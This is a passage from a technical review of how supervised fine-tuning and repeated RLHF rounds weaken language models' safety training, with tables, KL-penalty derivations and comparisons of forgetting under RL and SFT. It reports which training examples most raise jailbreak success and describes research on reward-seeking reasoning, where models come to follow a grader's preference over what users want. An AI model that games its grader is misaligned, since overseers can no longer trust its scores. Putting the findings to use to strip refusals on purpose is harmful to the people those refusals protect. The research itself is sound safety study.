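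Some results from other groups are hard to reconcile with strong, general elasticity. If any kind of later training triggered it, the mathematical and medical questions that Cao and colleagues used should have done as much damage as their general instructions, but they did less. Strong elasticity should also make new safety training difficult, but Zhang and colleagues needed only one example. Elasticity may still describe a tendency, but a developer could not use it to predict which batch will do damage.

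### Which examples do the most damage

Bach and colleagues compared individual training examples by the size of the gradient each produced in the original model. In supervised fine-tuning, a large gradient usually means that the target answer differs a lot from what the model would have written. They suspected that these differences are greatest where safety training had moved the model away from its pretrained habits, so that training on these examples would undo the safety training.

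Two chat models were fine-tuned on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000. One selection had the examples with the largest gradients, one was random, and one had the examples with gradients closest to the median. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
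| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The number of examples and the training settings were the same each time, so the differences in results come from which examples were chosen. The models also became more fragile. After Bach and colleagues made random changes to the parameters, the models trained on the examples with the largest gradients kept 62 to 72 percent of the original safety margin, while those trained on examples with gradients near the median kept 83 to 88 percent.

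In a longer series of four tasks, examples with the smallest gradients did even less damage to safety than those near the median. On Qwen3-4B, for instance, the attack success rate averaged 3.0 percent with the smallest gradients and 6.0 percent with moderate ones. But models trained on the smallest-gradient examples also did 0.8 to 1.9 points worse on the tasks, so part of the benefit may come from learning less. Learning less cannot explain all of the benefit, because the examples with the largest gradients gave the worst results on both safety and task performance.

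Many of the damaging examples were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. The dataset's answer might be a word or two, whereas a chat model would normally write a full paragraph. Short answers also tend to produce larger gradients, because a long answer averages over many tokens whose effects partly cancel. This makes it hard to tell whether the damage comes from the size of the gradient or the format of the answer. Comparing long and short answers with gradients of the same size would help to separate the two.

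The few-tokens account may also help explain this result, because an answer of one or two words consists entirely of opening tokens. Training on such answers acts directly on the part of the response where Qi, Panda and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. Dolly may also be partly responsible. In the four-task series, Bach and colleagues trained on it first to reduce excessive refusals, so they expected it to make the models more compliant.

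They also looked for signs of elasticity, a pull back towards the pretrained model. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen's KL divergence from its pretrained version was 0.14, compared with 0.18 after training on examples near the median. Its divergence from the original chat model was 0.25, compared with 0.17. Llama moved in the same directions but stayed much closer to its chat version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Elasticity would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that weakened refusals, since a pretrained model has never learned to refuse.

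A more specific test compared each example's gradient with the direction from the chat model's parameters back to the pretrained ones. It used only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed most in a given part of the model. In one part of Qwen's final layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those near the median. In part of Llama's final layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. There was no difference in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this support preliminary, and the gap in Llama is too small to be strong evidence.

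In the four-task series on Qwen-2.5-7B, training on moderate examples lowered the average attack success rate much more than gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. The rate was 36.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.2 percent with clipping and 10.2 percent with moderate examples. Bach and colleagues infer that the damage comes from the particular examples and not only from the size of the updates, so leaving those examples out is a possible remedy. However, the clipping test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales every update according to the recent size of the gradients. Clipping therefore has only a limited effect on how far the parameters move.

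Everything above concerns supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, the model learns from its own responses, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so mismatches as large as those caused by a one-word target should be less common. This is one reason to expect on-policy training to do less damage. But the size of an RLHF update also depends on the reward, so even a likely response can produce a large update if it scores far above or below the others.

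### Why some traits spread in reinforcement learning

Research on reinforcement learning has focused more on which habits the reward makes more common than on which examples do damage. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses an idea from population genetics to predict these changes, combining a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning with its selective advantage, meaning how much better it scores than the alternatives. This predicted the effects of reinforcement learning more accurately than the starting frequency alone. The starting model helped predict the outcome, but the frequency of safety-relevant behaviours could still change dramatically during reinforcement learning.

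Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops the idea into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. For example, working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on both spreadsheet and poetry prompts, while a trick specific to spreadsheets doesn't help with poetry.

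An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. The threshold for this is roughly a straight line when rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so making the reasoning ten times rarer at the start multiplies the diversity it needs by a roughly constant factor.

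RLHF favors general compliance over refusal, because refusal earns reward only on harmful prompts, while a habit of giving people what they ask for earns reward on nearly every prompt. If that habit spreads through the shared parameters to harmful requests, the resulting loss of refusals falls between forgetting and reward-driven change, because training rewarded compliance in general but never compliance with a harmful request. Removing harmful prompts from the batch would not prevent this loss.

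The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens such general habits is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used further training to teach each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, using versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify which part of o3's training caused the effect.

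## How small shifts add up over repeated rounds

The erosion argument's fourth premise is that nothing corrects a loss of safety before the next round. If so, a loss too small to notice in one round could become serious after several. Whether losses build up depends partly on the reward and partly on the KL penalty's reference model. For prompts in the training batch, a short calculation shows the effect of both.

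### The best policy for a single prompt

Suppose first that training can change the answers to each prompt separately. The best policy for a prompt then depends only on that prompt's rewards and on the reference model. Training maximises the usual RLHF objective without the average over prompts:

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a new distribution π\*. Multiply each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

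$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into F makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$F(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

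The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this result as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses. The smaller β is, the stronger the tilt. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

### When the tilt makes a model less safe

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used this formula to work out how training changes safety. Let s(y) be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so that the average of s is the share of safe responses. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the weight that the formula gives to each response. The share of safe responses under the best policy is the reference model's average of s × w, divided by its average of w. Since a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, the change in safety on the prompt is

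$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal.

If safe responses earn more than unsafe ones, the covariance is positive and safety rises; if they earn less, it is negative and safety falls. When the reward is independent of safety, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. For example, a program that checks mathematical answers would give no reward to any reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. Refusals and compliant answers would have equal weight, so training would not change their probabilities.

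### Three rounds of training

Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 10 percent of the time and a safe answer the other 90 percent. The unsafe answer earns one point more, and β is 1. Its weight is then e, about 2.72, while the safe answer's weight is 1. After one round, the probability of the unsafe answer is

$$\frac{0.1\times 2.72}{0.1\times 2.72+0.9\times 1}\approx 0.23$$

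The covariance formula gives the same result. Dividing the covariance, −0.155, by the average weight, 1.17, gives −0.13, so the share of safe answers falls by 13 percentage points, from 90 to 77 percent.

If the developer replaces the reference model with the newly trained version before the next round, the tilt applies again to a model that already gives the unsafe answer 23 percent of the time. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the best policy is the same as before.

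| Round | Unsafe answer earns more, reference replaced each round | Unsafe answer earns more, reference fixed | Both answers earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 10% |

In the first column, each round multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by 2.72, so a model that starts with 0.1 percent unsafe answers reaches about 2 percent after three rounds and 52 percent after seven.

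Gains in safety build up in the same way. If the safe answer earned the extra point instead, the unsafe share would fall from 10 percent to about 4 percent after one round and 1.5 percent after two. One round that favours the safe answer by a point would exactly cancel an earlier round that favoured the unsafe answer by a point. The fourth premise therefore fails if later rounds include the relevant prompts and reward safe answers strongly enough.

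The reward gap and β affect these results only through their ratio. With the β of 0.01 that Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models, a reward gap of 0.01 points would produce the same table.

Cho and colleagues also derived a worst-case limit for prompts on which reward and safety are related. Safety can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In this example, the limit after one round is 44 percentage points, while the actual loss is 13. After three rounds with a new reference each time, the limit is well over 100 points, so it no longer rules out any loss of safety.

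### Fixed and replaced reference models

The apparent safety advantage of a fixed reference in the table depends on which model the developer fixes. Suppose an SFT model gives the unsafe answer 23 percent of the time, and a round of safety training with a one-point reward for the safe answer reduces this to 10 percent. The next round includes the same prompt but rewards both answers equally. If the reference is still the SFT model, the best policy returns to 23 percent, because the penalty now pushes the model back toward its behavior before safety training. If the reference is the safety-trained model, the best policy stays at 10 percent. For retention, the best reference is usually the most recent version that passed its safety tests.

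Developers have also replaced the reference model for other reasons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the SFT model as the reference in the first iteration and the previously fine-tuned checkpoint in later ones. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when it applied reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long series of training runs on a small reasoning model. As the policy moved away from a fixed reference, the KL term came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy several times, usually when validation scores had dropped or stopped improving. Those scores covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle. If the model had lost some of its refusals,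 the scores would not have changed, and each replacement would have made that loss part of the new reference.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that k rounds of training, with the reference model replaced each round, have the same best policy as a single round with the penalty reduced from β to β/k. For example, three rounds at β = 1 have the same best policy as one round at β = 1/3. A developer who keeps β fixed for those three rounds therefore still weakens the penalty threefold relative to the original model.

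This equivalence holds only for the best policy, and actual training can behave differently. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger reward model. In one run they set β to 0.3 and regularly replaced the reference, and in another they set β to 0.06 and kept the reference fixed, so the two should have matched after about five rounds. The runs scored similarly on the training reward, but the larger reward model rated the run with replacements much higher. On a broader set of instructions, replacement did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and worse for the third. Replacing the reference can therefore improve a model's performance on its task, but none of these tests measured safety.

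Losses can also build up without an explicit reward or KL penalty. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a model that generates several outputs, lets a user pick one and trains on the picks. When the user chooses from a very large number of outputs, t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty weight β of 1/t. Over many rounds, the model concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reached the same limit when it ignored differences between users.

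Choosing between only two outputs has a weaker effect. In the example above, it would raise the unsafe share from 10 to 14 percent in the first round, not to 23. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the drift stays bounded if every round mixes in data from a fixed source. If half the training data came from the original model and half were outputs chosen from a very large number of candidates, the unsafe share in the example would settle at about 34 percent instead of approaching 100.

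### What the KL penalty leaves unguarded

The objective contains no reward or penalty for prompts outside the batch, so the formula for the best policy makes no prediction about them. The result that an independent reward leaves safety unchanged therefore applies only to prompts in the batch. Cho and colleagues found little change in harmfulness after training on mathematics and code, but their theorem cannot explain this finding because they tested with harmful prompts of a kind that the training data did not contain.

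How absent prompts change depends on shared parameters, which the formula ignores. In the earlier interference example, the model complies with the harmful prompt 1 percent of the time, and that prompt has an overlap of 0.6 with a harmless one in the batch. Suppose the model already answers the harmless prompt 99 percent of the time, and the reward for answering exceeds the reward for refusing by β. The best policy raises the comply score on the harmless prompt by 1. Interference then raises the score on the harmful prompt by 0.6, which increases compliance with it from 1 to 1.8 percent.

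If each version becomes the next reference, the harmful prompt's score rises by another 0.6 every round, and after five rounds the model complies 17 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model on that prompt is then 0.33. But the penalty covers only the harmless prompt, where the divergence from the original can't exceed about 0.01 even if the model always answers, because the original already answers 99 percent of the time.

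A fixed reference would hold compliance with the harmful prompt at 1.8 percent if every round used the same harmless prompt, but new rounds usually bring new prompts. Suppose the second batch contains a different harmless prompt that has no overlap with the first but also has an overlap of 0.6 with the harmful one. The policy hasn't moved on this new prompt, so the new prompt's score can also rise by 1. Compliance with the harmful prompt then reaches 3.2 percent, as it would if the reference had been replaced. Fixing the reference prevents build-up on prompts that keep appearing in the batches, but not necessarily on prompts that never appear.

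In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out that if the average KL divergence on a set of prompts is κ, the share of unsafe answers to those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). A drop from 99 to 90 percent refusals, for instance, has a divergence of 0.14, which allows a change of up to 27 percentage points. This limit holds only for the prompts and context in which the divergence was measured. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without that prompt. The small divergences they recorded during training with the system prompt therefore do not limit the change in ordinary chat.

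Close to the reference model, the penalty grows with the square of the change in the parameters, and it weights each direction of change by its effect on answers to the training prompts. Directions that barely affect those answers add almost nothing to the penalty. If a batch contains only ordinary requests, a change that mostly affects refusals could be in one of these directions. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will be preserved, though the parameters will move that way only if the reward pushes them there, directly or through interference.

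*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) deliberately uses the same property. During safety training, it applies a KL penalty only to harmless prompts, to keep ordinary answers close to the original model while letting answers to harmful prompts change. A later round of training on ordinary user prompts also applies the penalty only to those prompts, which unintentionally leaves the safety-trained answers to harmful prompts free to change.

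Adding a few harmful prompts to training gives limited protection because the penalty is averaged over all prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that a limit on average divergence still allows large changes on particular prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the model's refusal rate on it falls from 99 to 50 percent. The divergence on that prompt is 1.6, but the average over the batch rises by only 0.0016. This averaging wouldn't matter if training could change each prompt's answers separately, since the reward for the harmful prompt is averaged in the same way. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reward gains on the other 999 can outweigh the penalty on the harmful one. At a β of 0.01, an update that gained 0.00002 points of reward on each of them would more than offset the penalty.

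Some training has no such penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the algorithm's limits on each update.

### Training stops before the optimum

PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the best policy, and developers stop them after a limited number of steps. Developers also now use low penalties. NVIDIA, for example, set β to 0.0001, at which a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of a response by e^10,000. The best policy would then produce almost nothing except the highest-scoring responses, but no ordinary run gets that far, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

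Stopping early also makes it harder to tell fixed references from replaced ones. If the first round in the example raised the probability of the unsafe answer from 10 to only 15 percent, a second round with the same fixed reference could raise it further towards 23 percent. A developer would see a rise in both rounds and might conclude that the loss had no limit. The developer would need a longer series of rounds, or a direct comparison with a replaced reference, to tell the two cases apart.

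### Why an old reward model becomes less reliable

The calculations so far use the same reward in every round. In practice, a reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from an earlier policy. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the comparisons, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

Reinforcement learning makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so the resulting errors do not simply average out. If the old reward model happens to score a new kind of unsafe answer one point too high, the table of three rounds would apply to that answer even if human raters would mark it down. The same can happen when users like an unsafe answer.

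Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this problem over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses to 1,000 instructions, the larger model compared them, and a small reward model learned from the comparisons. In the first round, the larger model's scores for the policy's responses collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its SFT version reached about 200.

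The most reliable method was to restart each round from the SFT model and train the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. This narrowed the gap between the reward model's scores and the larger model's scores, though a small gap remained after the fourth round. Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse. That policy exploited errors in the reward model again in the second round, and its average score from the larger model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. New comparisons did not fix the problem, partly because the policy's responses had become less varied, which left fewer alternatives for training to reinforce.

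The policies that continued from the previous round also had a new reference each time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the starting point and the reference. It also measured general answer quality, not safety, and used models that were tiny by current standards. Still, the failure bears on the fourth premise, because fresh feedback alone did not undo the effects of an earlier round.

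A reward model's errors can shrink as training continues. In the summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, this happened late in each round, after the reward had levelled off. They attribute this to training settling in regions where small policy changes barely affect the reward. A developer who stops each round as soon as the reward levels off and then replaces the reference might therefore start the next round with a less accurate reward than one who trains for longer.

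## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Most of the direct evidence that harmless training data can weaken refusals comes from SFT. If reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other behaviour much less, this evidence gives much less reason to expect continued RLHF to erode safety training. In several experiments since 2025, researchers trained models on the same new task with each method and measured how much the models got worse elsewhere. The results suggest that reinforcement learning does disturb other behaviour much less.

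### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For SFT, the example answers came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. They measured how much the language models had forgotten with six standard benchmarks, on subjects such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

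A model may forget less simply because it learned less, so a fair comparison has to hold learning constant. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given score on the new task. As that score rose, old abilities stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting. The larger 7B and 14B models showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on chemistry.

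The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many equally good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to end at one near the starting point. Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly with brief working 30 percent of the time, correctly with long working 10 percent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it does only that, the model ends up always correct, with brief working 75 percent of the time and long working 25 percent, the same ratio as before. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on a dataset that contains only long working would also make the model always correct, but with long working every time, at a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

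Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, when rewards are 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes idealised conditions that real neural networks do not fully meet.

Further experiments tested which feature of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong answers. A variant that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers, forgot about as much as SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses, known as on-policy data.

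### A law of forgetting

The same study looked for a single measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best candidate was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and τ is the new task. This is called forward KL. It averages over the responses that the original model gives, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over those of the trained policy.

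Most of the evidence that forward KL predicts forgetting comes from a toy problem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on forward KL explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for reverse KL and 34 to 58 percent for measures of how far the weights had moved. For the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent.

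In the toy problem, it was possible to calculate the correct labelling closest to the original network's own guesses. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. On this account, reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting, and SFT can match or beat it if the examples lead to a solution close to the original model.

The law describes what usually happened in these experiments, and none of the benchmarks measured refusals or toxicity. If it also held for refusals, a developer could be warned of forgetting by watching the divergence on new prompts, without running any safety tests. However, a small divergence on the training prompts guarantees nothing about other prompts, as the calculations for repeated rounds showed.

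### Learning from the model's own responses

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers used for SFT. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Lost" is the average fall on other tests, so a negative figure is an improvement.

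| Model and new task | SFT gained | SFT lost | GRPO gained | GRPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

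The other tests included two on safety, WildJailbreak, which uses disguised harmful requests, and WildGuardTest, which measures refusals. Chen and colleagues reported these two only as part of an average. Each average covers five tests, so a loss of 0.2 points means 1 point in total. Refusals could have fallen by 10 points only if the other four tests had improved by 9 points between them, which seems unlikely. The 3.4-point loss for Llama is less reassuring, because it means 17 points in total, most of which could have come from the safety tests.

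Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation that represents the model as a curve with two humps, one for what it already knows and one for the new task. SFT has to assign probability to every example it receives, and it takes some of that probability from the old hump. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it can move the new hump into place and leave the old one largely unchanged. But reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT when the simulated model had only one hump, and it began to forget even with two humps when the new target was far away.

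The simulation's target distribution also includes a peak for the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar advantage for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but also for a target that explicitly retains the old behaviour. Ordinary user prompts provide no such target for harmful requests, so neither result covers training in which refusals are absent.

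### Where the explanations part

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the trained model ends up from the original, and that using on-policy data is one way to keep it close. Chen and colleagues emphasize the data themselves, which have to be updated as the model changes.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments distinguishes between the two ideas. They had the original model answer the training questions, kept the correct answers and used them for SFT. The argument in *RL's Razor* implies that these filtered answers come from the nearest fully correct policy, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks when trained on general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 points when trained on the larger model's answers. When they generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data,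 most of the forgetting disappeared in the two Qwen models they tested.

This may still be consistent with the KL law, because the trained Llama model had diverged far from the original (39.3), well past the nearby solution that its training data represented. But it had diverged less than the model trained on the larger model's answers (48.4) and had forgotten more. Across all the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues compared, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52, so forward KL accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

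Other tests of the law have also had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but had only six results for each combination of model and task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning had a larger divergence than its SFT counterpart but kept more of its earlier skills. It also kept about 68 percent of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the circuit they had identified in the original model, compared with 52 percent after SFT. However, they measured divergence on prompts for the old skills, whereas the law concerns the new task. Their reinforcement learning also started from the SFT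 model, so the comparison shows the effect of a further stage of training rather than how the two methods differ from the same starting point.

A developer could reasonably look more closely when KL divergence jumps, but a small divergence is too weak a signal to replace a test of refusals.

### How much depends on the settings

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach published the most serious challenge to the general claim, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that earlier researchers often chose SFT settings that maximised the score on the new task, then blamed SFT for the forgetting. They repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss of earlier abilities.

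In another test, on tool use with a Qwen 7B model, gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. Joshi and colleagues also trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. Changing only the second stage's settings preserved what the model had learned in the first. An on-policy alternative to SFT worked across a wider range of settings, but it could also lose a lot of retention for a small gain on the new task.

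Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, and reported that SFT then fell short on the new task even with more training. Their test used the original model's own answers and only two learning rates. The objection applies less to *RL's Razor* because it compared many settings, although its SFT runs on language models never used a learning rate below 0.00001.

The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen3 model to train a smaller Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model. The Gemma model, which had less in common with the teacher, forgot across a much broader range of tests. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a simple mathematical model of classification, even correct examples cause forgetting if training also copies their style, because fitting the style can shift the boundary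 between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness avoids this, at least in the idealised version.

A model can also lose what on-policy training has taught it. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting during training on a fixed set of prompts. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so which of these prompts drive learning keeps changing, and the model can lose answers it had mastered.

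One experiment isolated this effect by using the successful answers from GRPO runs for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. It measured how far the model's success rate on each test prompt had fallen from its best level. For a Llama model trained on programming, the average fall was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 points after shuffling. The fall was larger in the original order for all six combinations of model and subject. The test prompts covered the same subjects as the training data, so the model was still practising similar problems, whereas harmful requests missing from the batch would get even less rehearsal.

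These studies support the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT under common settings and needs less careful tuning to get good retention. It can still cause harmful forgetting if done carelessly, and careful SFT can retain nearly as much.

### What happened to safety

Cho and colleagues directly tested the safety of Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on mathematics or code, and before and after SFT on mathematical reasoning. They used 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five collections, including 1,000 from BeaverTails, a broad set of harmful requests. An automated classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT.

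The averages combine very different models. The table weights the published results for each collection by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
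| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average rate of harmful answers fell after RLVR only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that gave harmful answers to about 60 percent of the prompts before RLVR and so had little safety behaviour to forget. Harmful answers became more common in the other four comparisons. Three of these matter most for retention because they started from instruct models, which had already gone through post-training. Harmful answers rose by an average of 2.3 points in those three.

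The 32B model showed the clearest loss. Its rate of harmful answers to the BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, while its rates on the other four collections changed little. Given the published standard errors, a rise that large is hard to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts. But the result comes from one training run, and repeated runs can differ by several percentage points.

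The comparison with SFT also has problems. Other groups trained both SFT models, on different data, and the two differ from each other by 19 points, so the choice of data matters a great deal. The SFT models had also learned far more. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the original 32B model scored 81.6 percent, the RLVR version 82.2 percent, and the SFT models 93.2 and 91.6 percent. A method that barely changes the MATH500 score might be expected to preserve most of the old behaviour. RLVR did raise the pretrained 7B model's MATH500 score from 64.6 to 78.2 percent with only a small rise in harmful answers, but that model had not been through safety training.

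A better experiment would train copies of one safety-trained model on the same problems, some with RL and others with SFT, until their scores matched. *RefusalGuard* (2026) provides the closest evidence for SFT. It fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Cho and colleagues also list as training data for their RLVR models, and safety fell substantially. But Cao and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics mostly changed refusals by only a few points, so the subject alone doesn't determine how much SFT damages safety.

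Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, audited a wider range of behaviour in released reasoning models. Whether GRPO or SFT looked safer depended on the behaviour tested. With neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7 percent for the ordinary instruct models, 31.4 percent for those trained with GRPO and 41.9 percent for those trained with SFT. Stereotyping was highest after GRPO, at 14.4 percent, compared with 4.5 percent after SFT and 4.9 percent for the instruct models.

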